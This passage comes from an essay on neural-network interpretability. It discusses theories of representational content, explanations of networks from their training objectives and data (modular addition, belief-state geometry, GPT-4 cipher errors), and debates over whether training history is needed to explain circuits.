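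Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleological theories of content to language models. These theories hold that what a state represents depends on the function it was selected for. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through human writing, and training must have selected the state because it carried that information. Next-word prediction doesn't obviously meet the selection requirement, because its goal is within language. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet it, because an answer's accuracy depends on the world and not just on text.

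They argue more tentatively that next-word prediction is sometimes enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict moves from records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that mark a square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When they edited the activations to flip a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Since tracking the board helps predict legal moves, training plausibly selected for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the same holds for CLIP, whose objective was only to match images with captions.

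Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning contributes too little to a model's abilities to account for the difference between having meaning and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaningful states don't depend on impressive output, since simple organisms have them too. A more practical difficulty is that human raters reward answers they believe to be true. Fine-tuning may therefore select states that track the raters' beliefs, which would differ from the truth wherever the raters are wrong.

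Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects more generally that causal relations and selection history are only concepts about how representations connect to the world, not the connection itself. But every theory is a description of its subject, and nobody counts that against a theory of digestion, for example.

### Content from present relations alone

Other theories of content leave history out. In conceptual role semantics, a state's content depends on its role among the system's other states. Harding observes that to cover content about the outside world, such a theory must either add a separate account of reference or let the roles extend beyond the system.

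According to theories of structural correspondence, content comes from a match between relations inside the system and relations in what it represents. The network that adds modulo 113 is a good candidate for this kind of content, because composing its rotations matches adding numbers. The match depends only on the weights, but it doesn't determine which number each state represents.

Suppose that we multiply every number by 3 modulo 113. Then 50 becomes 37, 80 becomes 14, and their sum, 17, becomes 51. Since 37 + 14 = 51, the relabelled network still adds correctly. This works for multiplication by any number from 1 to 112, because

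k(a + b) = ka + kb (modulo 113),

and because 113 is prime, no two numbers ever receive the same label. There are thus 112 equally good ways to assign numbers to the network's states. The training pairs would fit all of them as well, since the relabelling turns correct sums into correct sums. What makes an input stand for 50 is the way Nanda and colleagues used it. In this case, training on the pairs adds nothing that present relations lack, unless the history includes the researchers' own conventions.

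### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends. Davidson said that it could not recognise them, because it had never met them, and that it could not mean anything by its words. *What really lives in the swamp* presents Swampman as a challenge to theories on which something is a representation because of its selection history, and notes that some philosophers hold similar views of function and computation.

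Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a version of the Swampman thought experiment in which an untrained language model happens to start with exactly the weights of a trained one. Each account of function or content implies something about such a copy.

| Account | Source of the standard of error | Consequence for the chance copy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | The capacity someone wants to explain, if anything | Its parts have the same functions as the original's |
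| Selected effect | The past effects that preserved a part | Its parts have no functions and can't malfunction |
| Harding | The task the researcher specifies | It represents the same things, relative to the same task |
| Shea | Outcomes that some process has stabilised | It represents nothing until such a process has acted on it |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The effects that training selected for | It represents nothing, though a little training would begin to change that |
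| Conceptual role or structural correspondence | The system's present relations | It represents the same things, as far as those relations determine them |

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that there would be no objective basis for calling some of the copy's outputs correct and others incorrect. This conclusion is easier to accept for a language model than for a person, since few people have firm intuitions about what a random network's outputs mean.

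They also consider a model that is trained only on next-word prediction but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was also fine-tuned. On their account, the first model would lack any content that the second got from fine-tuning. Two models could then give the same outputs and respond identically to every ablation while their states represented different things.

If that is right, content has no effect on any output beyond that of the weights. It can help explain why a network has a state that tracks the Othello board, which is part of the origin question. This also clarifies Saphra's worry about what the structures in a network are for. If "for" refers to selected effects, people who study only the final weights lack the relevant facts by definition. If it refers to causal roles, the weights contain those facts, and whether knowing the history helps researchers find them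 is an empirical question.

### Interpretability without content

If researchers described only causal roles and not representational content, most of their results would still hold, including the effects of ablations and the steps of the addition algorithm.

In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the internal states that carry content, and help predict the results of interventions. Causal roles are enough to predict those results and to separate information that a network uses from information that is merely present, but they don't explain error unless someone specifies a task.

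In the waltzes example, a researcher could still say that BERT's activation resembles those it usually has for verbs, and that moving that activation changes the verdict. The researcher could also still repair the fault. The researcher would lose only the claim that BERT mistook a noun for a verb, which an engineer who already knows the right answer might not need. Avoiding such claims could also prevent some mistakes if networks have contents that match no human concept, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect they may.

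Detecting lies is harder without reference to what a model's states represent. Williams and colleagues describe studies that used probes on a model's activations to tell whether a sentence was true. One of these studies presented the result as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better data sets and changed the activations to check whether this affected the output.

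These checks concern causal roles, but to call a model's statement a lie, researchers must also show that the state represents the statement as false, not just as something people seldom believe. They can test the model on popular misconceptions, which are false but widely believed. If the state marks a misconception as true, the disjunction problem returns. The state may represent truth and be wrong about this sentence, in which case a model that repeats the misconception is mistaken rather than lying. Or the state may correctly represent what people believe, in which case the probe was not detecting lies.

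## What the objective and the data explain, and what they leave open

Researchers can try to explain a trained network by its training objective and data instead of looking inside it. This approach appeals to people who doubt that anyone will ever describe a large network's weights in a way people can understand.

### A short recipe for a complicated network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students read and understand such code. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how the network tells a cat from a dog.

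They explain the difference by how far each can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such rules for Go. Even if we count only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. A network that plays Go well therefore has to store a great deal of information.

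Recognising objects is similar, because much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from general principles. Lillicrap and Kording's example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A person or a network can learn such facts only from experience, and people know roughly 30,000 categories of object. In 2019, researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and people couldn't make sense of even those compressed versions.

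Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining networks by their architecture, objective and learning rule, because these fit into a few equations. They also consider this knowledge more useful in practice, since someone who knows how to train an image classifier can change the training method to build something else, rather than just using existing weights to classify images.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) renews the worry about compression for today's models. Their weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and a billion times smaller. The essay argues that if a text that short captured what a model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. A short explanation may still capture the main patterns, but it will omit unusual cases, which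 are often the dangerous ones. The essay cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers worked for months to find components that seemed to perform one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Instead of Lillicrap and Kording's remedy, the essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons. These patterns are still properties of the finished network, so even if nobody can explain a network weight by weight, it doesn't follow that the best explanation is about training.

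Interpretability researchers can also reply that they don't need to fit a whole model into a paragraph. A paragraph can explain how to look up a word in a dictionary, even though it can't hold the dictionary's contents. Similarly, a network's facts about balloons and bicycles may be incompressible even if it retrieves both by the same few steps. This reply is weaker against the point about unusual cases, since an explanation of the usual steps may not cover inputs that the network handles differently.

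The recipe is also less short than it looks. Code, data and random seed together determine the weights, apart from rounding, so

length(weights) ≤ length(code) + length(data) + length(seed) + a constant,

where length means the length of the shortest full description. For an image classifier, the code is short but the data are enormous. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this. They write that nobody could communicate the contents of such a data set to another person in a meaningful way. Their recipe is short because it refers to the data without describing them.

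The network that adds modulo 113 is an exception, because a single line describes its data. A few pages of code, the rule for addition and the random seeds would be enough to reproduce its roughly 227,000 weights. But someone who read only those pages wouldn't learn that the network adds by rotation, so a short description of how to make a network can leave out how it works.

### Marr's three levels

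The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels:

- the computational level, which concerns what the system computes and why,
- the algorithmic level, which concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes between them, and
- the implementation level, which concerns how physical parts carry out those steps.

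At the computational level, the addition network adds modulo 113. At the algorithmic level, it does this by composing rotations. The implementation level is the chips the network runs on. Circuits belong mostly to the algorithmic level, while an explanation from the objective and the data starts at the computational level.

Knowing a network's training objective doesn't fully reveal what the network computes. The addition network's objective covered only its training pairs, but the network computes other sums too. A chatbot asked to decode a message was trained mostly to predict the next word of ordinary text. Such a mismatch between task and training can explain mistakes.

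### Predicting the errors of language models

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out to predict such mistakes without looking inside a model. They call their approach teleological, from the Greek word for goal, and compare it to explanations in biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year, remembers places better than the related scrub jay, which depends less on buried food. Knowing the problem each bird has to solve is enough to predict this difference.

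For a language model, McCoy and colleagues consider the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. The task is to predict the next word, so the model should favour outputs with a high probability given the input. By Bayes' rule, the output that maximises P(output | input) also maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is in general. It shouldn't matter when only one output is right. In the rot-13 cipher, for instance, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so a coded message has exactly one solution. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose it puts P(input | output) at 0.6 for the right sentence and 0.4 for a wrong one, and the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 4, so the wrong sentence gets the higher probability.

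McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would make more mistakes when the right answer was improbable text. To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news service, made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and very improbable versions by shuffling the words. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, and that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output. The table gives some results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

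| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the task | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4's mistakes also fit the explanation. Given a coded version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is wrong but fluent English. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to spell can't be the cause.

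This is a success for explanation from the objective and data, because McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from facts about training. But they predicted only that one case would be harder than another, not how much harder it would be or which steps inside GPT-4 produce the wrong sentence. They say that a model might show this behaviour without calculating the two factors in Bayes' rule. They also didn't train models on a different objective for comparison, so their evidence that next-word prediction causes the errors is indirect.

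OpenAI's o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering, provides a partial comparison. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

Task rarity had a weaker effect. At first o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of tasks, but it was so accurate that a difference might not have shown. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but it generated far more text before answering when it used second letters.

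McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training in reasoning and the remaining errors to next-word prediction. That is plausible, but they could have explained almost any result afterwards by choosing between the two objectives. OpenAI also hasn't published exactly how it trained o1, so the researchers had to assume that next-word prediction was part of the training. When developers keep the training secret, explanations based on the objective can depend on guesses about what it was.

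*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar case with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 decoded a message in a simple cipher, but its written reasoning kept returning to the fact that the result didn't make sense in English. The model then failed to encode a message with the same kind of cipher. These studies cover models from 2023 to early 2025, so they are evidence about how training influences errors, not about what the newest models can do.

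### Predicting the geometry of activations

McCoy and colleagues predicted outputs, while *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used the training data to predict what a network's activations would look like.

Their starting point is a source that produces symbols while moving between hidden states. One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the source is can give each of the three positions a probability. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. After a symbol x, the observer updates it:

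new belief in j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(x and a move to j | i).

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position and sees a 1 and then a 0. By the rule, the observer now assigns a probability of 1/2 to the source being about to produce its fixed 0 and 1/2 to its being about to produce its fixed 1. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, but the two belief states lead to different predictions later. If the next digit is 0, this observer can be certain that a 1 follows, while a new observer who has seen only that 0 assigns a probability of 2/3 to a 1.

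A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next digit would lose information it needs to predict the digit after that. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to keep the whole belief state, even though training rewards them only for predicting the next digit.

They first tested this with a source that has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. If we plot every belief state that can arise as a point in a triangle, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from the source and used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-dimensional activations that matched the belief states. They found one that showed the fractal.

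Regression can find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fit improved during training. It held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The pattern vanished when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

A second source produces two random digits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations in the network, compared with 31% for distances between next-digit predictions. The network evidently represented more information than it needed to predict the next digit.

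In this network, however, the researchers found the belief states only when they combined the activations of all layers. Their theory can explain why the last layer lost some distinctions between belief states, since that layer needs only the information that predicts the next digit, but it doesn't determine how the other layers divide up the information.

The task also does not require the geometry that Shai and colleagues found. They report that someone built a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The data explain why a good predictor needs the information in the belief states, but something else, such as a tendency of gradient descent, must explain why the trained network represents it linearly.

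Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their networks use the belief states, for example by changing them and watching the output. They also worked with sources they knew exactly, which had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Nobody knows the source of ordinary text exactly. The belief states for realistic data would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold only a compressed version. The theory may still help when a source is easy to describe. In a board game such as Othello, the board position determines which moves can follow, so the belief states correspond to board positions. That would explain why Othello-GPT tracks the board.

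### Deriving the waves in the addition network

The most exact explanation of this kind concerns modular addition. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks use waves for this task, when other solutions also fit the data. They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input:

scores for (a, b) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ.

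Here uᵢ(a) and vᵢ(b) are the weights neuron i gives to the two numbers, and wᵢ lists its weights to the possible answers. Adding by rotation requires multiplication, which squaring provides because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv.

Their explanation relies on the margin. For any pair of numbers, take the score of the right answer and subtract the highest score of a wrong one. The margin is the smallest such difference over all pairs, with the weights scaled to a fixed total size. When training penalises large weights, a large margin is an advantage, since the network can then separate right answers from wrong ones with smaller weights. An earlier theorem makes this precise. If training minimises

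loss + λ · (size of the weights)ʳ,

the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as λ approaches zero.

To find that solution, Morwani and colleagues wrote each neuron's weights as a sum of waves. They showed that the neuron's average contribution to the margin depends on the sum, over all frequencies, of

(strength in u) × (strength in v) × (strength in w),

while the penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose that a neuron puts all its strength into one frequency, with a value of 1 in each of u, v and w. The product is 1. If the neuron divides its strength equally between two frequencies, each value falls to about 0.71, each product to about 0.35, and the total to about 0.71. Concentrating on one frequency is therefore better by about 40%.

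The full theorem covers any prime modulus p above 2 and any such network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency. Other solutions fit all the data without this pattern, but they have smaller margins. In the researchers' experiments, networks of this type approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron came to use a single frequency.

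Nanda and colleagues discovered the waves, but a description of the circuit doesn't explain why the network learned them. Morwani and colleagues showed why a preference for small weights favours them. The preference matters as much as the data, because the data alone allow solutions without such waves.

The second part of the theorem doesn't fit Nanda and colleagues' network. In a solution with the largest margin, every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron, but the network used five of the 56 frequencies possible for p = 113. A shortage of neurons isn't an obvious explanation, because the network had 512 and the theorem requires 448.

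The architectures differ in other ways too. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks used far fewer frequencies when they learned their own embeddings, as Nanda and colleagues' did, or had more than one hidden layer. In those networks, the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

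McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few frequencies can be enough. Suppose that a network draws m frequencies at random from those available for a modulus n and gives each the same weight. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a 10% gap. Five is therefore a reasonable number of frequencies for Nanda and colleagues' network, but the calculation doesn't show which five to expect.

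Morwani and colleagues' theorem also describes the best solution but not how training reaches it, and it assumes that the network trains on every pair, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) says that explaining precisely how the waves emerge is still an open problem. It proposes that a network learns waves one at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each new one. This account, too, concerns a small network with squaring neurons.

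### Different algorithms from the same data

The objective and data apparently don't determine which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the same addition problems, modulo 59, but varied how much the attention layer could treat different positions differently. The networks with full attention seemed to use the clock algorithm, while those with uniform attention seemed to use the pizza algorithm.

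In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between two numbers on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line.

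The method has a weakness. Opposite numbers such as 5 and 11 have their halfway point at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the network can't tell their sum from that of 1 and 7. The formulas for the score of an answer c reflect this:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency in a network with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network used several frequencies, which compensated for the weakness. It answered 33% of the pairs correctly with one frequency and 91% with three.

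Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers that answered every test pair correctly, only 34% arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, while others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves. The threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have been imperfect clocks or pizzas. Zhong and colleagues left these other networks largely unexplained.

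Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. They think the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.

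If they are right, the account of Nanda and colleagues' addition network may need correcting too. The waves and the final sum would remain, but the attention layer would add the two numbers' waves, and the MLP neurons would have to do the multiplying. McCracken and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later study, go further and treat all known solutions as versions of one general strategy, in which several frequencies each narrow the answer to a set of candidates and only the right answer is in every set.

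The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm includes. The general strategy covers both the clock and the pizza, just as "sort the list" covers many sorting methods. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a real difference in a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its neurons needed four dimensions, and the points formed the surface of a doughnut. The data and task were the same, so the difference came from the architecture. Because the training data are the same for every candidate algorithm, researchers learned all this from the networks' activations and scores.

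### How far networks converge

Modular addition is a narrow task, and Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even across different kinds of data. If that is true in general, someone who knew only the task might be able to predict much about a network's internals.

But similarity depends on what researchers measure. Zhong and colleagues compared how strongly a score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. By that measure, their main pizza network was 99% symmetric and their main clock network 33%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the shapes formed by groups of neurons and found the clock and pizza networks nearly identical. Both measurements can be correct, so researchers who claim that networks converge have to specify in what respect.

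Two other studies from 2025 make strong convergence less likely. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same output, and found very different internal organisation. Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on one artificial task. The models generalised in different ways, and their attention patterns helped to predict which way a model would generalise. Someone who knew only the task couldn't have predicted this for a particular model.

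### What training settles

A standard formula gives the limits of what the objective and data can determine. For a network that assigns probabilities Q to possible outputs, when the data follow probabilities P, the average loss is

E[ H(P(· | x)) + KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x)) ], with x drawn from the training distribution.

H is the unpredictability of the data, which no network can reduce. KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right ones, and it is zero only when they match. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore give the right probabilities on every input in the training distribution. The formula doesn't constrain the network's outputs on other inputs, or how it computes its probabilities.

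For example, a network that had only memorised the addition network's training pairs could have had almost the same training loss and failed on the other pairs. Weight decay makes such a network less likely, but this effect depends on the optimiser and the length of training as well as the data.

The objective and data explain a network's internals best where every good solution must share some feature. For example, any network that perfectly predicts each next symbol from Shai and colleagues' sources must somehow track the distinctions that matter for later symbols. Where several solutions are equally good, the objective and data can at most make one of them more likely. Addition networks trained with a penalty on large weights are likely to use waves, and networks trained by gradient descent seem likely to represent belief states linearly, although the evidence for both comes from small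 models.

Neither the objective nor the data determine which five frequencies an addition network uses or which layers of a transformer hold its belief states. A researcher could repeat the training run with the same seed and get the same weights, but would still have to examine them to find out. Knowing the data can make that examination much easier. Shai and colleagues found a fractal in 64 dimensions because they had worked out beforehand what shape to look for.

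## Training history as a test of claims about mechanisms

People who say that researchers need a network's training history may mean either of two things. They may mean that the history is part of the explanation, so an account of a circuit is incomplete until it covers how the circuit arose. Or they may mean that the history is evidence about which explanation is right, in which case the explanation itself doesn't need to mention it.

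The screening-off argument bears only on the claim that the history belongs in the explanation. Suppose that H is a hypothesis about what a component contributes to the output. Someone who could work out every consequence of the weights would find that

P(H | weights, history) = P(H | weights),

because the weights already settle H. Researchers have the weights too, but in practice they know only the results of the tests they have run. For them, P(H | test results, history) can differ from P(H | test results).

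### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun its migration on a particular night in August. He called the shortening days and the arrival of a cold air mass proximate causes. His ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects, which are scarce in a New Hampshire winter, and that they have inherited genes that make them respond to the season.

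Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided his subject into four questions. Most of them have a counterpart for networks.

| Tinbergen's question | Asked about a bird's song | Asked about a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What sets off the song, and how do the brain and muscles produce it? | Which inputs activate the circuit, and how does it compute its output? |
| Development | How does a young bird come to sing? | How did the circuit form during this network's training? |
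| Survival value | How does singing help the bird survive and reproduce? | How does the circuit lower the loss? |
| Evolution | How did the song arise from the songs of ancestral species? | No clear counterpart |

Training builds one network, as development builds one animal, but it also has something in common with natural selection. Saphra likens training to evolution, while *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) likens it to the growth of an embryo.

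Biderman and colleagues complain that most interpretability research neglects training, which they call the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds. But biologists often count development as a proximate cause and evolution as an ultimate one, and training resembles both, so it is hard to say which side of Mayr's distinction it falls on. Conley (2020), in *Mayr and Tinbergen*, argues that the distinction doesn't divide Tinbergen's questions neatly.

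Conley also argues that Mayr allowed proximate causes to contribute to evolutionary explanations, along with chance and other causes. Such causes can also help explain how a network develops. Whether training preserves a circuit depends on what the circuit computes, and the addition network's five particular frequencies presumably depend partly on chance in its starting weights. Explaining how a mechanism arose may therefore require a good account of how it works.

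### Saphra's argument

Saphra made her case in a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. The title is her name for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. For centuries, she writes, Europeans thought a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest. They could hardly have recognised that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's habit evolved.

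Interpretability researchers who see only a finished network may mistake an inessential structure for an essential part. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it did something early in training and has since lost its use. It may also be a side effect that never did anything.

In Saphra's main example, words closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar activations in some language models, which suggests that the models build sentences up from phrases. But closely linked words, such as those in "football match", also occur together very often, and that alone could make their activations similar. Saphra thinks the order in which models learn helps to decide between these explanations. Models learn short-range patterns first, and they learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them out of familiar short phrases.

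She proposes that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several copies saved during training. She grants that watching training can't establish causes without experiments, and that some claims don't require studying training at all, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She jokingly compares such claims to what ancient people believed about organs, correctly that eyes see and hearts pump blood, and mistakenly that brains are refrigerators.

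About 1,700 years before Darwin, the physician Galen used experiments on the brains and nerves of living animals to argue against Aristotle's view that the brain cooled the blood. People can correct a false account of what an organ does without knowing how it evolved, and the same could be true of a network and its training.

The essay mostly supports the claim that history is evidence. In a 2025 *Quanta Magazine* interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra puts more weight on history as explanation. She says most researchers try to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. That is the origin question, and the need for history in answering it isn't in dispute.

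Biderman, Saphra and colleagues want the whole field to study training. They would measure progress by three abilities: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, correcting a training run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces chosen properties. Researchers can already predict a model's loss fairly well, but little else. For instance, nobody knows what proportion of women in the training images would make an image generator depict each profession with its real share of women. Matching that share in the training images doesn't achieve this.

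They reply to four opposing views:

- Some engineers think that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough. Biderman and colleagues answer that without a theory nobody can anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work elsewhere.
- Sceptics think that networks are too complicated, or training too random, for any theory. Biderman and colleagues point to the laws that predict loss, and to thermodynamics and genetics, which deal successfully with random processes.
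- Others expect AI systems to do the research, whether or not people can follow it. Biderman and colleagues reply that this would produce better models without producing understanding.
- Some safety researchers say that there is no time to wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick fixes but blame the reliance on them for many recurring failures.

None of these opponents has to believe that the weights are enough to explain a network. Someone could accept all four replies, and even help build a science of training, while still thinking that an explanation of how a circuit works can leave out its history. Biderman and colleagues' more relevant argument is that most circuit studies examine a single model, often a single saved copy, and that claims about structures can mislead when nobody has checked them across training. Their main example is a kind of neuron in image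 classifiers.

### Neurons that respond to one class

Many neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average activation on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. This selectivity doesn't by itself show that the network uses such neurons to recognise cats.

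Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need class-selective neurons, which respond more strongly to some classes than to others. They added a penalty on average selectivity to the loss and trained 20 networks at each penalty strength. In ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, and accuracy returned to about its original level. Reducing selectivity below 0.10 lowered accuracy by increasing amounts.

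Another network, ResNet20, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. When Leavitt and Morcos increased selectivity, accuracy dropped in every network they tried. They also checked whether the networks with reduced selectivity had moved it from single neurons into combinations of neurons. The most selective combinations they could find had become less selective too.

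*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks develop such neurons at all. It follows a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes through its training data. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

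Ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first few epochs than later, but even then it did less damage than ablating random neurons. In the last group of layers, ablating the most selective neurons did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then suppressed selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Strong suppression from the beginning lowered accuracy throughout training. When suppression began after one to five epochs, accuracy was almost normal. When it lasted for only the first few epochs, the networks took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

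The researchers conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from a brief period when the network needed them. They suspect the neurons provide crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost like a linear function, but don't know how this helps later learning.

Saphra uses the case as a warning, as do Biderman and colleagues, but both accounts simplify it. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks do better when researchers prevent these neurons from developing. That is true of moderate suppression in ResNet-18, but in ResNet-50, mild suppression made little difference and strong suppression from the start did harm. The selective neurons in the last layers are also important to the finished network, so "vestigial" applies only to those in earlier layers.

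### Moving the onset of syntactic attention

The class-selective neurons turned out to matter less than they seemed to, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that a structure some researchers already doubted mattered more. In BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, some attention heads attend from a word to its grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its object. They called this syntactic attention structure and measured it by comparing a grammatical analysis read off the attention weights with one based on linguists' annotations.

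BERT's loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention spiked at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve on a grammar test where it has to prefer the correct sentence in a pair such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

This order suggests that the attention structure helps the model to learn grammar, but something else could have caused both changes. To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

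λ · (the sum of the attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives average results from three random seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | Score on general language tasks | Score on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
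| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

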